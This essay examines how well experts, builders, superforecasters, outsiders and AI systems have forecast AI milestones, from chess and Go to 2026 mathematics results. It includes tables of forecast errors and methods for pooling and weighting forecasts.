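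Researchers gradually lowered the best known exponent for matrix multiplication to about 2.37, and many expected the true value to be 2. In October 2026 OpenAI published an AI-generated method that reaches 9/4, or 2.25, and in November it added a proof that no method can do better. Andreas Maier's *Matrix Multiplication Has an Exponent of 9/4, OpenAI Claims, and Not 2* (2026) covers both results.

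Extrapolating from past progress would not have helped either. Between 1990 and 2024 the best known exponent fell only from 2.3755 to 2.3713, and at that rate it would have taken about a thousand years to reach 2.25. The theorists correctly believed that much faster methods existed, but they misjudged where the improvement would stop.

Their belief also rested on weaker evidence than the number theorists' did. Computers had checked trillions of the zeta function's zeros, any of which could have refuted the Riemann hypothesis, but nothing comparable had tested whether the exponent was 2. Two was the simplest possible answer, each improvement had moved towards it, and nobody had found a reason why the improvements should stop sooner. These theorists assumed they would have seen some sign of any obstacle, whereas Go experts had assumed that known obstacles would last.

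## Comparing the groups across all the cases

Anyone can make experts look foolish, or prescient, by choosing which forecasts to repeat, so a fair comparison needs a rule for choosing them. A forecast counts here if it meets four conditions:

- It gives a date or a range of dates.
- Someone recorded it before a machine reached the milestone.
- The milestone is definite enough for people to agree on when it happened.
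- It comes from an identifiable person or group.

This rule excludes much of the familiar evidence. After AlphaGo's first victory became public, the AI researcher Victoria Krakovna told Conn that many experts had not expected AI to crack Go in the next decade, but she named no experts and gave no dates. Michael Bowling's "five years at most" is excluded because it was published only after DeepMind's announcement, and AlQuraishi's private estimate about protein structure is excluded because he recalled it after he knew the result. Karpathy's "really, really far away" and Bridson's "very far away" include no dates. The audience at the Turing centenary chose between dates by a show of hands, but nobody counted the votes.

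The rule also excludes calculations that people could have made but didn't. Extending the ratings of Belle and Deep Thought gives 1997 for chess, but it's easy to pick the right two points once the answer is known. Forecasts of "never" can pass the rule, but they can't be included in an average. Several came from strong chess players, including Kasparov, so leaving them out makes task specialists look better at forecasting than they were.

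### Failures that people quote and successes they remember

Writers like to quote striking failed predictions, and which ones they choose depends on when they are writing. *Computer Chess*, an essay from the years between Deep Thought's loss to Kasparov and Deep Blue's victory, lists the builders' broken promises, including a claim by Deep Thought's developers that the world title was three years away. After 2016, people mostly quoted the pessimists. The LessWrong post *June 2012* describes the pessimists at the Turing centenary as "World Champions of computer science", though few of them had worked on Go. A news item reposted under the headline *AI experts thought computer couldn't beat* (2016) takes its hundred-year forecast from Piet Hut, an astrophysicist.

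Popular quotations also exaggerate the optimism of early AI researchers. Muehlhauser (2016), in *What Should We Learn from Past AI Forecasts?*, traced the best-known remarks to their sources. Herbert Simon did write in 1960 that machines would be capable of any human work within twenty years, but he added that people would keep an economic advantage in some jobs, such as operating earth-moving equipment and serving customers face to face. A 1970 article in *Life* magazine quoted Marvin Minsky, another founder of AI research, as promising a machine of average human intelligence in three to eight years. Minsky denied having said it, and the reporter also got Alan Turing's first name wrong, calling him "Ronald".

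Forecasters tend to recall their hits more than their misses. Looking back in HuffPost UK, Levy mentioned his 1986 chess forecast but not his 1989 answer of 2014. He did admit in the same article that he had been telling people Go would take until about 2035. The inventor Ray Kurzweil correctly predicted in 1990 that a computer would beat the chess champion by 1998. According to AGIRecord, a website that tracks such claims, he also expected telephones to translate in real time and speech recognition to replace keyboards during the 1990s, but neither happened on schedule.

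A bet is harder to misremember. In the 1993 chess newsgroup thread to which Phelps contributed, Steven Edwards described a $50 bet he made in 1985 that a program would pass a rating of 2400 by the end of 1990. He won with about a year to spare, then went double or nothing on a program reaching world champion level by the end of 1995, which none did. Without the second bet, he would look like an excellent forecaster.

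### A share of panellists reported as a probability

Some questions have answers that can't be scored in the way readers expect. The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel described three possible worlds in 2030, after slow, moderate or rapid AI progress. In the rapid one, AI writes prize-worthy novels and does years of research in days. The panel's organisers then asked what percentage of panellists would say, at the end of 2030, that each world best matched what had happened. The average expert predicted that 23% would choose the rapid one.

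Murphy and colleagues first reported this as a 23% chance of rapid progress, which is a different thing. Suppose a panellist thinks rapid progress has probability q. If it happens, a share a of the panel will choose "rapid", and if it doesn't, a smaller share b will choose it anyway. The share the panellist should expect is

s = qa + (1 − q)b

With q = 23%, a = 90% and b = 20%, s comes to 36%. That is the best answer under the squared-error scoring the panel used, while under a rule based on the size of the error it would be 20%. Working backwards is worse. If someone with the same views about colleagues answered 23%, the implied probability of rapid progress would be

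(0.23 − 0.20) / (0.90 − 0.20) = 4%

Nobody knows each panellist's a and b, so nobody can recover the probabilities. One superforecaster said afterwards that he had misread the question, and others probably had too. After critics on a discussion forum pointed out the problem, the organisers changed the wording in the report and in their announcement, *Introducing LEAP*, which now gives the figure as a share of panellists.

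The organisers asked panellists to predict a vote because people in 2030 may disagree about whether progress was rapid. A vote will have a definite result, so the organisers can pay for accuracy. The drawback is that the score will partly measure how well panellists predict one another. Also asking panellists how likely they thought rapid progress was would have shown what they believed, though nobody could have scored their answers.

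### The forecasts that pass

A few less familiar forecasts also satisfy the rule. In June 1989 John McCarthy, who had lost his bet against Levy, thought it plausible that programs able to beat the champion would exist within ten years. Compute!'s *Deep Thought* (1990) reports that Jim Adams of the Association for Computing Machinery predicted a computer champion within four years. In the 1993 newsgroup thread, six readers other than Hyatt gave answers for a full match: 1994, 1996, 2003, 2008, 2020 and never. The philosopher Nick Bostrom wrote in *Superintelligence* (2014) that Go programs were gaining about one dan a year and might beat the world champion in about a decade.

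In the table, "curve" marks a forecast that extended a measured trend. A predicted date with "by" is the forecaster's latest date, so its ratio is an upper limit. Members of a group count only in the group's row, so Levy's 2014 has no separate row. The table omits the large surveys of machine learning researchers because each covered dozens of milestones, and only those that AI has reached would have a ratio.

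| Forecaster | Kind | Made | Predicted | Reached | Wait ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Chess** | | | | | |
| Simon | builder | 1957 | 1967 | 1997 | 0.25 |
| Averbakh (grandmaster level) | task specialist | 1963 | about 1998 | 1988 | 1.4 |
| McCarthy (beating Levy) | builder | 1968 | by 1978 | 1989 | 0.48 |
| Papert (beating Levy) | builder | 1969 | by 1974 | 1989 | 0.25 |
| Thompson | builder | 1980 | by 2011 | 1997 | 1.8 |
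| Newborn | builder | 1984 | 1989 | 1997 | 0.38 |
| Hyatt | builder | 1984 | about 2000 | 1997 | 1.2 |
| Levy's line | task specialist, curve | 1986 | 1994 | 1997 | 0.73 |
| Kasparov (beating a grandmaster) | task specialist | 1988 | 2000 or later | 1988 | above 14 |
| Berliner | builder and task specialist | 1989 | 1992 or 1993 | 1997 | 0.38 or 0.50 |
| Poll of 43, mean | mixed insiders | 1989 | 2005 | 1997 | 2.0 |
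| McCarthy | builder | 1989 | by 1999 | 1997 | 1.3 |
| Adams | outsider | 1990 | by 1994 | 1997 | 0.57 |
| Kurzweil | outsider | 1990 | by 1998 | 1997 | 1.1 |
| Hsu and colleagues | builders, curve | 1990 | 1992 | 1997 | 0.29 |
| Marsland | builder | 1991 | by 2016 | 1997 | 4.2 |
| Hyatt | builder | 1993 | 2010 to 2020 | 1997 | 4.3 to 6.8 |
| Newsgroup readers, median | outsiders | 1993 | about 2005 | 1997 | about 3 |
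| **Go** | | | | | |
| Hut | outsider | 1997 | 2097 or later | 2016 | 5.3 or more |
| Hsu | builder | 2007 | by 2017 | 2016 | 1.1 |
| Hearn's hardware sum | outsider, curve | 2008 | 2040 | 2016 | 4.0 |
| Yamashita | builder, curve | 2011 | 2015 | 2016 | 0.8 |
| Coulom | builder | 2014 | 2024 | 2016 | 5.0 |
| Bostrom | outsider, curve | 2014 | about 2024 | 2016 | 5.0 |
| Schaeffer | builder | January 2016 | 2017 or 2018 | March 2016 | 8 to 16 |
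| **Later milestones** | | | | | |
| Efros (object detection) | builder | 2014 | 2015 | 2019 | 0.2 |
| AlQuraishi (protein structure) | builder, curve | 2018 | 2022 | 2020 | 2.0 |
| Hypermind (MATH test) | outsiders | 2021 | 2025 | 2022 | 4.4 |
| Hassabis (Millennium problem) | laboratory staff | January 2025 | January to July 2026 | September 2026 | 0.6 to 0.9 |
| Panel's median expert (Millennium problem) | mixed | 2025 | 2038 | 2026 | 12.5 |
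| Mayland (Millennium problem) | superforecaster | 2025 | 2031 to 2033 | 2026 | 6 to 8 |
| Metaculus (Millennium problem) | mainly outsiders | 2025 | 2031 | 2026 | 7 |
| Metaculus (Riemann hypothesis) | mainly outsiders | 2025 | 2059 | 2026 | 34 |

Of these 33 forecasts, 22 put the milestone too late and 11 too early. Only 12 came within a factor of two (a ratio between 0.5 and 2). The forecasts divide by kind of forecaster as follows, with Berliner counted among the builders and Mayland among the outsiders.

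| Kind | Forecasts | Too early | Too late | Within a factor of two |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Builders | 17 | 8 | 9 | 6 |
| Task specialists | 3 | 1 | 2 | 2 |
| Laboratory staff | 1 | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| Mixed groups | 2 | 0 | 2 | 1 |
| Outsiders | 10 | 1 | 9 | 2 |

The typical builder was badly wrong, but builders as a group erred almost equally in both directions. Their median ratio is 1.1, and the individual ratios run from 0.2 to at least 8. The outsiders' median is between 4 and 5. Task specialists are hard to judge because they have only three rows, one of which is Levy's straight-line forecast. When they relied on their judgement of the game, the dates they predicted were too late, and the excluded forecasts of "never" erred in the same direction.

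The period of a forecast matters as much as the forecaster's profession, though. Of the chess forecasts, 8 were too early and 10 were too late, while of the forecasts about later cases, 3 were too early and 12 were too late. Builders also made more forecasts that were too late than too early in the later period, by four to two. All seven outsider forecasts from that period had ratios of 4 or more, but three of them concern mathematics, where the median expert on the panel did no better.

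Six forecasts extended a curve, and three of them came within a factor of two, compared with nine of the other 27. This small advantage depends on which curve the forecaster chose. Levy and Yamashita, who extended the programs' overall playing strength, got ratios of 0.73 and 0.8, while the two hardware-based forecasts, by Hearn and by Hsu's team, were much less accurate. Bostrom's rate of one dan a year was reasonable, but his forecast of a decade implied a gap of about ten grades, when that year's handicap games put it at three or four.

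Levy and Hearn each made both a calculation and a guess. Levy's trend line was much more accurate than his guess, but Hearn's guess of ten years was much more accurate than his calculation. So extrapolating a trend is not reliably more accurate than judgement, even when the same person does both.

### How few events there are

The 33 forecasts concern nine outcomes. Three of those belong to one long climb in chess, and the other six all depended on deep neural networks. If each of the 15 later forecasts were equally likely to be too early or too late, the chance of 12 or more being too late would be about 2%. Counted by field (Go, object detection, protein structure, the MATH test and research mathematics), most forecasts were too late in four fields out of five, and luck alone would produce four or more such fields about 19% of the time. Even five overstates the number of independent cases,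 because one technology drove all of them. A sceptic could fairly say that the whole table shows two surprises, that chess took longer than the early builders hoped and that neural networks improved faster than nearly everybody thought.

The table also leaves out every milestone that machines haven't reached. I. J. Good, a mathematician and wartime codebreaker, guessed in 1959 that a really useful artificial brain would take "20 years multiplied or divided by 1 1/2", which means it would arrive between about 1972 and 1989. He expected it to design better machines and set off an explosion of progress. Muehlhauser reports that Good's guess moved to 1978 in a 1962 paper and to about 1994, give or take ten years, by 1970. If Good's machine arrived tomorrow, the 1959 forecast would have a wait ratio of 20 / 67 = 0.3, and the ratio falls each year the machine doesn't arrive.

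Good was not unusual in forecasting machine intelligence too early. In a 1972 survey of 67 British and American computer scientists in or near the field, 27% expected machines with adult human intelligence within 20 years, 32% in 20 to 50 years and 42% later than that. The 50 years ended in 2022, so about six in ten were too early. If the table could include their answers, late forecasts would lose their 22 to 11 majority.

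### What comparisons of AI timelines found

In *How We're Predicting AI—or Failing To*, Armstrong and Sotala (2012) examined whether experts and non-experts forecast human-level AI differently. They took the 95 predictions that gave a timeline from a database of 257, reduced each to a single date, and compared the 62 "expert" predictions with the 33 "non-expert" ones. Of the expert predictions, 21 (34%) put human-level AI between 16 and 25 years away, as did 13 (39%) of the non-expert predictions. Fifteen predictions that had already failed followed a similar pattern. They concluded that experts were indistinguishable from non-experts.

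Armstrong and Sotala's comparison of experts and non-experts rested on a spreadsheet mistake. Grace (2016), in *Error in Armstrong and Sotala 2012*, noticed that the published data had no column for whether a person was an expert. Armstrong and Sotala had instead used a column that recorded how each prediction was justified, with "expert authority" as one possible entry. An AI researcher who gave an argument could therefore be counted as a non-expert, and a journalist who quoted researchers could be counted as an expert. Five people, including Good and Kurzweil, appeared in both groups. Armstrong and Sotala acknowledged the error.

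Sorting people by what they do gives a different picture. AI Impacts' *Group Differences in AI Predictions* reports these medians for predictions made since 2000:

| Group | Median date for human-level AI |
|---|---|
| Futurists | 2031 |
| Researchers working on general AI | 2033 |
| Other AI researchers | 2051 |
| Everyone else | 2101 |

Among researchers, the people closest to the attempt to build human-level AI expect it soonest. AI Impacts suggests that they may know more, or that the field may attract people who are already optimistic about it. If only optimists entered the field, its predictions would be too early even if people's guesses in general were right on average. We can't tell the two explanations apart from the predicted dates alone, because human-level AI hasn't arrived.

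The sample isn't very diverse either. Muehlhauser estimates that about 70% of such predictions come from three groups: the earliest AI scientists, a close-knit set of 1990s futurists, and people one interviewer questioned in 2011 and 2012.

Armstrong and Sotala's explanation of why such forecasts are poor doesn't depend on the faulty column. Experts do well when they get quick feedback, and nobody forecasting human-level AI had any. They also distinguished "grind", which people can schedule, from insight, which they can't. Their example of insight was the Riemann hypothesis, which they thought probably wouldn't be solved soon because it had been open for so long. AI proved it 14 years later, but used so much computing that the work might count as grind.

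### Specialists against skilled generalists

Many people who distrust expert forecasts cite the psychologist Philip Tetlock, who collected political predictions for his 2005 book *Expert Political Judgment*. Good Authority's *Does anyone make accurate geopolitical predictions?* reports that in one long-term study of this kind, people often struggled to beat simple statistical models, even in their own fields. The book's main comparison was between specialists and "dilettantes", who had doctorates but were forecasting outside their exact speciality. Undergraduates did far worse than both groups. The book is therefore evidence that narrow specialisation adds little to broad competence, which is a weaker claim than the one readers commonly remember, that amateurs match experts.

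Tetlock later co-led the Good Judgment Project, whose most accurate volunteers became known as superforecasters. Subject knowledge mattered there too. According to AI Impacts' *Evidence on good forecasting practices from the Good Judgment Project*, the best forecasters scored higher on political knowledge and intelligence, thought more open-mindedly and updated their forecasts more often. A model combining such traits had a correlation of 0.64 with accuracy, accounting for about 41% of the variation.

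The project's most famous result is that superforecasters beat intelligence analysts by 30%, even though the analysts could read secret material. The *Washington Post* columnist David Ignatius reported something like this in November 2013. The study usually cited for it compared the project with a prediction market in which analysts traded on the same 139 questions. On a version of the Brier score, which measures error, the analysts' market got 0.23 and the project's best method got 0.15, about 35% lower.

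That gap doesn't measure what the slogan claims, for several reasons that technicalities, Misha_Yagudin and Arb (2022), in *Comparing top forecasters and domain experts*, set out along with their commenters:

- The project's figure pooled thousands of ordinary volunteers with a few dozen superforecasters.
- The method gave more weight to people with good records, then pushed the pooled probability towards 0 or 1. The analysts had only a thinly traded market.
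- When the volunteers used a market as well, they did about as well as the analysts. A plain average of the volunteers' forecasts was notably worse.
- Analysts could answer questions outside their speciality, so their market may not represent expert opinion.

Urtubey De Césaris and Koehler, of the company that grew out of the project, accept that no data directly compare superforecasters with analysts. They add that fewer than 20% of the 139 questions had closed when Ignatius wrote, so his source remains unclear. The 2022 review found only one study that compared a crowd of forecasters with a crowd of experts, and the forecasters' advantage was about 3%. Its tentative conclusion on AI was that expertise might help in forecasting machine learning. Samotin, Friedman and Horowitz (2022), who studied why the agencies used these methods so little, see crowd forecasts as a complement to analysts,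 not a replacement.

### Did insiders miss systematically?

The best evidence that experts predicted advances too late comes from the 2022 survey of machine learning researchers. Its organisers chose the questions before anyone knew the answers, and all nine misses were too late. The panel's forecasts on mathematics were also too late, and Murphy and colleagues note that the vast majority of the panel's forecasts fell far short of what laboratory leaders were warning about. A plausible cause is that AI researchers learned in the 1970s how wrong the first generation had been, and Muehlhauser found that they guarded against overclaiming afterwards.

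The best evidence against the view that experts tend to predict advances too late is the 2016 survey, in which, by Alexander's count, researchers predicted them too early as often as too late. The researchers expected a robot to fold laundry as well as the best people by about 2021, but in mid-2023 none could. The chess builders and the computer scientists of 1972 more often predicted advances too early. The nine milestones of 2022 are also fewer than nine separate surprises, because five of them arrived together with ChatGPT.

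Both survey results fit slow adjustment rather than a fixed bias towards pessimism. Progress sped up between the two surveys, and researchers' guesses only partly caught up. Insiders in the 1960s were too optimistic because progress turned out slower than their first successes had suggested. If AI progress slowed sharply in 2027, many of the current panel's forecasts would start to look too optimistic.

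## How much weight to give expert forecasts of AI

Anyone who receives one probability from AI experts and another from superforecasters has to combine them somehow, and ignoring one of the two is also a choice of weights. There are two common formulas. The linear pool is a weighted average,

p = w·p₁ + (1 − w)·p₂

where w is the weight on the first forecaster. The logarithmic pool works with odds, o = p / (1 − p), and multiplies them:

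o = o₁^w × o₂^(1 − w)

The pooled probability is then o / (1 + o). If one forecaster says 50%, another says 2% and both get equal weight, the linear pool gives 26% and the logarithmic pool gives 12.5%.

The linear pool makes sense when one forecaster probably understands the question and the other doesn't, but nobody knows which. The logarithmic pool makes more sense when both understand it fairly well and each has made some random error. However many forecasters there are, the logarithmic pool gives a probability of zero if any one of them does.

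### Turning a record into a weight

One method weights each group by the probability it gave to past outcomes. Multiply together the probabilities that a group gave to everything that happened, and call the product L. Someone who began by trusting both groups equally should now give the first a weight of

w₁ = L₁ / (L₁ + L₂)

This is Bayes' rule, the standard formula for revising a belief based on evidence. It assumes that one of the two groups has the right probabilities.

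On four settled questions in the 2022 tournament on long-term risks, about three AI test scores and the Olympiad gold medal, the experts gave what happened a higher probability than the superforecasters did. Multiplying each group's four probabilities together gives a ratio of about 65 to 1 in the experts' favour, which would give them a weight of 0.98. But that treats the four outcomes as independent, which they weren't. If they are worth k independent surprises, the ratio is 65^(k/4), or about 2.8 to 1 for a single surprise.

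| Independent surprises (k) | Ratio in the experts' favour | Weight on experts |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2.8 to 1 | 0.74 |
| 2 | 8 to 1 | 0.89 |
| 4 | 65 to 1 | 0.98 |

A k between 1 and 2 is defensible because three of the outcomes were test scores that rose together, while the Olympiad gold medal came later and from models that reason at much greater length. But part of the experts' lead may come from a general tendency to expect fast change. A weight of 0.74 is a cautious choice for questions about AI test scores, and there is little reason to use it for anything else.

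The next table applies that weight to the four outcomes, treating each as a yes-or-no question.

| Outcome | Experts | Superforecasters | Linear pool | Logarithmic pool |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MATH score | 21.4% | 9.3% | 18.3% | 17.4% |
| MMLU score | 25.0% | 7.2% | 20.4% | 18.6% |
| QuALITY score | 43.5% | 20.1% | 37.4% | 36.5% |
| Olympiad gold by 2025 | 8.6% | 2.3% | 7.0% | 6.2% |

Even with the benefit of hindsight, the pooled forecast gives the Olympiad result only about a 7% chance. Giving the experts all the weight would raise that to just 8.6%. Both formulas always produce a figure between the two they start from, so changing the weights can't correct an error that both groups made.

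Some pooling methods can produce a forecast outside that range, but here they would have moved the forecast in the wrong direction. The Good Judgment Project moved its pooled probabilities closer to 0 or 1, on the theory that each forecaster holds only part of the evidence. A typical adjustment raises the pooled odds to the power 1.5, which would have cut the Olympiad forecast from 6.2% to 1.7%.

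### Cooke's method

Group weights depend on titles, which are a poor guide to who knows what. The mathematician Roger Cooke developed a way to weight individual experts, which risk analysts have used on nuclear accidents and volcanic eruptions. The analyst asks each expert test questions from the same field, whose answers the analyst knows or will soon know, and the expert gives a 5th, 50th and 95th percentile for each.

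Those three numbers divide the possible answers into four bins, which should catch 5%, 45%, 45% and 5% of the true values. Call these expected shares pᵢ and the shares that the bins actually caught sᵢ. For N questions, the analyst computes

X = 2N × Σ sᵢ ln(sᵢ / pᵢ)

The expert's calibration score C is the probability that a perfectly calibrated expert would get an X at least this large by chance. The analyst calculates it from the chi-square distribution with three degrees of freedom. A second score, the information score, is higher when the expert's ranges are narrower, so experts can't get a large weight just by giving very wide ranges. The expert's weight is proportional to C times the information score, or zero if C falls below a cutoff. The analyst then combines the experts' forecasts with a linear pool.

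Suppose two experts each give 5th, 50th and 95th percentile estimates for ten questions about AI. For the first expert, one true value falls below the 5th percentile, four between the 5th and the median, four between the median and the 95th, and one above the 95th, which gives a calibration score (C) of 0.83. The second expert underestimated progress, so five true values fall above the 95th percentile, four between the median and the 95th, and one just below the median. This gives a C of 0.0003, and the second expert's forecasts get no weight.

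But this calculation assumes the ten questions are independent, as the 65-to-1 ratio did. If ten AI questions from one year of fast progress carry only as much information as two independent ones, the second expert's C rises to 0.28, well above any usual cutoff, and the method would keep a forecaster it had just rejected. Its main advantage for AI is that it judges forecasters individually. The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel already asks its members questions with near deadlines that could serve as test questions, but it would have to collect them over several years, with both fast and slow progress, before the weights meant much.

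### Correcting the dates

If weighting can't fix an error that all the forecasts share, the remaining option is to correct the forecasts themselves. The simplest way is to divide each predicted wait by the typical ratio of predicted to actual waits in past forecasts. Outsiders' forecasts of AI milestones since 1997 had ratios of 4 or more, so a forecast of 24 years would become six years or less.

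Adjusting forecasts for past errors works only if new errors go in the same direction. Early builders of chess programs underestimated how long success would take by a factor of two to four. An official who applied that correction to Rémi Coulom's ten-year forecast for Go would have expected a wait of 20 to 40 years, but it took two.

The direction of forecast errors can also change much faster than that. In the AI Futures Project's scenario, *AI 2027*, AI takes over AI research during 2027. In February 2026, when events were running at about 65% of the scenario's pace, Lifland and Kokotajlo wrote that at that rate its final stretch, from automated coding to superintelligence, would fall between late 2027 and mid-2029. The blog Second Thoughts pointed out that the project's own estimate of how much AI was speeding up AI companies' work was only 17% of the predicted level. By November, the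 project thought this speed-up was five months ahead of the scenario. The measures aren't the same, since the 65% came largely from indicators such as test scores and data centres. Even so, anyone who responded in February by moving the scenario's dates later would have been correcting in the wrong direction by the end of the year.

Everyone's forecast ranges can be widened without knowing whether the forecasts tend to be too early or too late. In *What do XPT forecasts tell us about AI timelines?*, Hadshar (2023) reports that superforecasters in the 2022 tournament gave a median date of 2060 for "advanced AI", defined by a list of tests including a two-hour conversation with a sceptical judge. Their 90% range was 2035 to 2120, a little under a factor of three either side of the median wait of 38 years from 2022. Only about half of the 33 dated forecasts compared earlier were within a factor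 of three, and including nine in ten would take a factor of about 12. Applied to a 38-year wait, that factor gives a range from 2025 to roughly 2480.

A range this wide reflects forecasters' uncertainty, but it is almost useless for planning. Its one practical lesson is that, because the range includes early dates, even a forecaster with a median of 2060 should not have treated the next ten years as safe.

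### A trend as the third forecaster

Adding a forecaster who makes different errors improves a pooled forecast more than reweighting two who make the same errors. Trend extrapolation is a natural candidate, since even the tournament's median forecasts probably did not beat it. If a trend-based forecast had given the Olympiad result a 30% chance (an invented figure), weighting it at one third would have raised the pooled forecast from 7% to about 15%.

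A recent survey question shows how much the trend adds to expert forecasts. Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026) reports forecasts, collected from 20 April to 11 May 2026, of the longest software task an AI would complete 80% of the time by the end of the year. Task length was measured by how long the task takes a human expert, and the figure then stood at 1.5 hours. The median forecast was 3.4 hours for experts, 3.5 for superforecasters and 3 for the public. The experts' figure implies a doubling about every seven months. METR's related measure had been doubling almost twice a year, which would have given about four hours. On 8 May, before the survey closed, METR put Anthropic's Mythos model at 3 hours 6 minutes.

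So the trend was closer than any of the groups, but probably still too low. As with Hearn's calculation for Go, forecasters also have to choose which trend to extend, and if they pick one because they like its answer, it isn't an independent forecast.

### Company leaders and their interests

Company leaders did fairly well in Todd's comparison but worse in another. *Every AI forecast, graded against reality* (2026), AI Forecast Ledger's small tracker of prominent predictions, had judged five by September 2026. It counted one as a success, the prediction of a gold medal at the Mathematical Olympiad. Three of the four failures came from company leaders. Dario Amodei of Anthropic said AI would write 90% of code by 2025, Elon Musk said it would be smarter than any human by the end of 2025, and Sam Altman of OpenAI said agents would join the workforce that year. But five cases are very few, and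 the tracker picks the most publicized claims.

Leaders of AI companies have an interest in seeming close to success, since it attracts investors and staff, but they also see results before anyone else. The weight a claim deserves depends on how much more likely a leader is to make it when it is true than when it is false. For example, an executive might say "we are close" in 80% of cases where success is near and in 40% of cases where it isn't. The statement then doubles the odds, so a listener who thought there was a 10% chance that success was near should raise that to about 18%. If the executive would say it either way, the listener should not change their estimate.

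Nobody knows these percentages for any real executive. Outsiders can sometimes inspect the evidence themselves, as METR did at Anthropic in 2026, and then the discount for self-interest can be much smaller.

### AI systems as forecasters

By July 2026, several AI systems were statistically indistinguishable from superforecasters on ForecastBench, a test of forecasting skill, according to the Forecasting Research Institute's *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench*. The test draws some questions automatically from data series such as share prices, and others from prediction markets and forecasting websites. The leading system, from Cassi AI, breaks each question into smaller ones, searches for current information and combines the answers of several language models. It also ranked above the median superforecaster on the market questions, which depend more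 on judgement.

The human side of this comparison is weak, because the superforecasters answered their questions in 2024 and the AI systems have answered different ones since. The institute adjusts for difficulty, but the adjustment gets less reliable every year. Earlier in 2026, Good Judgment's *What Superforecasters Actually Said About ForecastBench* (2026) had also objected that many of the questions concern weather, sport and finance, where fast access to data matters more than judgement, and that with systems entering every two weeks, one was bound to pass the mark by luck. Good Judgment sells superforecasters' work, so it has an interest too, but both points are reasonable.

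The results of a direct contest were much like those on the benchmark. *FutureEval Summer 2026 Results* (Wilson, 2026) compared ten of Metaculus's professional forecasters with the ten best AI systems. The professionals led by 0.26 points per question, far too small a margin to distinguish from chance. They had led by 20 points in the second quarter of 2025.

Narayanan and Kapoor have predicted that AI will not meaningfully outperform trained people at forecasting geopolitical events, because so much of the remaining error is unavoidable. Astral Codex Ten's *The AI Superforecasters Are Here* calls this a great test case, since AI systems should pass the best humans within a year or two if their scores keep rising at the recent rate. Both sides would expect AI and human forecasters to be about equal now.

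The new forecasters, like the old ones, seem to underestimate progress in AI. In *The AI Forecasting Agenda*, Alexander (2026) writes that top human and AI forecasters have done so every year. In the summer of 2026 they gave only a 5% chance that AI would solve a Millennium Prize Problem that year, and it solved one in September. Reliance on base rates, which helps AI systems with other questions, may be one reason. In *Tetlock Among the Machines*, de Neufville (2026), who works with an AI forecasting company, thinks that AI systems' great advantage over people is that they can ground nearly every part of a forecast in historical base rates and detailed analysis. For a Millennium problem, the base rate was one solution in 25 years, or about 2% for half a year.

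If AI forecasters think much as superforecasters do, pooling them with superforecasters and experts as an equal third member counts one opinion twice and cuts the experts' share from a half to a third. AI forecasters may be more useful for their low cost than for their opinions. Astral Codex Ten got a forecast with 212 sources in five minutes for $8, so an AI system could answer hundreds of test questions of the kind Cooke's method needs, more than any human expert would agree to answer.

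### Does short-run accuracy carry over?

All of these weights come from questions that people could settle within a few years, but the weights are meant to inform decisions that depend on whether AI will transform the economy, or endanger people, over decades. Someone could be good at forecasting AI's test scores next year and still be unable to forecast its effects in 2060.

The tournament's organisers checked whether participants' accuracy on the 38 settled questions was related to their views on risks by 2100. According to the Forecasting Research Institute, the correlations were all close to zero and none was statistically significant. The most accurate quarter of participants did not lean consistently towards either higher or lower risk.

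This seriously limits what the weights can do, because reweighting individuals by their overall accuracy would not much change the tournament's overall forecast of long-run risk. The accurate forecasters may still be better than the rest at long-range questions, but nobody knows the answers to those yet. The 38 questions covered climate technology, nuclear weapons and bioweapons as well as AI, so the accuracy score measured much more than skill at forecasting AI. The next group of questions resolves in 2030.

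The near-term questions that haven't resolved yet will also give lopsided evidence. One asked whether the philosopher Nick Bostrom would affirm by 2030 that artificial general intelligence (AGI) exists. The AI experts' median forecast was 9%, though only five of them answered, and the superforecasters' was 1%. If he does affirm it, the evidence will favour the experts by 9 to 1, but if he doesn't, it will favour the superforecasters by only 99 to 91. It would take years of slow progress to offset one such surprise.

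Long-range answers also depend heavily on wording. After the tournament, the superforecasters who had put advanced AI in 2060 were asked again, with a definition that required cheap AI to be fully substitutable for human labour. Their median was then a 13% chance by 2070. Hadshar also found that about 26% of superforecasters gave AGI at least an even chance by 2070, but about 38% agreed that it would arise by the end of 2072. Giving the experts' date of 2046 a weight of 0.74 and the superforecasters' 2060 the rest produces 2050, and equal weights produce 2053, a small difference when a change of definition can move the answer by decades.

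### The expert panel's dates

The panel's 2026 survey asked when most of its own members would agree that AGI exists. The definition requires a commercially available system that outperforms a 90th-percentile professional on at least 90% of the useful tasks in every mainly non-physical occupation, at no more than five times the cost of human labour. The median expert gave an 80% chance of this before 2100, with a median date of 2050 if it happened. The superforecasters also gave 80%, with a median of 2047.

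The date of 2050 leaves out the 20% chance that AGI doesn't arrive this century. Including that possibility, the chance of AGI by 2050 is 0.8 × 0.5 = 40%. The experts' other figures give 20% by 2039 and 60% by 2065, so the chance reaches 50% in about 2057.

How much weight each group gets hardly matters here, since the experts' and superforecasters' forecasts are only three years apart. Weights that mark superforecasters down for their 2022 forecasts may also be out of date, because they don't reflect what superforecasters have learned since. The panel rates AI's expected importance in 2040 on a ten-level scale, where credit cards are a 7 and the rise of humans is a 10. Among people who answered in both mid-2025 and spring 2026, the experts' average rose from 7.86 to 8.06 and the superforecasters' from 7.50 to 7.89, which roughly halved the gap.

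Correcting the forecasts for past errors changes the expected date far more than changing their weights does. Dividing the 24-year wait to 2050 by 4, a typical ratio of predicted to actual wait in recent forecasts that were too late, gives 2032. Dividing it by 0.5, which would have been about right for some of the chess builders, gives 2074. The panel's short-range forecasts favour the earlier date because they also look too late. Its median expert expected AI to complete eight-hour software tasks 80% of the time by 2030, and the superforecasters said 2028. Starting from METR's May figure, even the older doubling rate would reach that level early in 2027. The survey also closed four months before the first Millennium proof, so the panel might answer differently now.

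### The AI Futures Project's revision

The AI Futures Project went much further in its *Q3.5 Timelines Update* of 10 November 2026 (Lifland, Halstead and colleagues, 2026). It said a "superhuman AI researcher" would probably arrive in 2027 unless companies deliberately slowed down. The term means an AI so good that a company would rather lose all its human researchers than do without it. The project also gave a 35% to 65% chance that AI able to automate all white-collar work would arrive before 2028.

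Their main evidence was METR's study of Anthropic. METR spent 11 weeks on it, with access to internal data and staff. According to 凤凰网's *前OpenAI研究员改口* (2026), a Chinese news report on the revision, METR estimated that since October 2025 the company's models had been gaining on a combined index of tests about 1.9 times as fast as before. It guessed that AI's own contribution now accounts for about 80% of the extra speed. AI is therefore multiplying the pace of progress by about

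1 + 0.8 × 0.9 = 1.7

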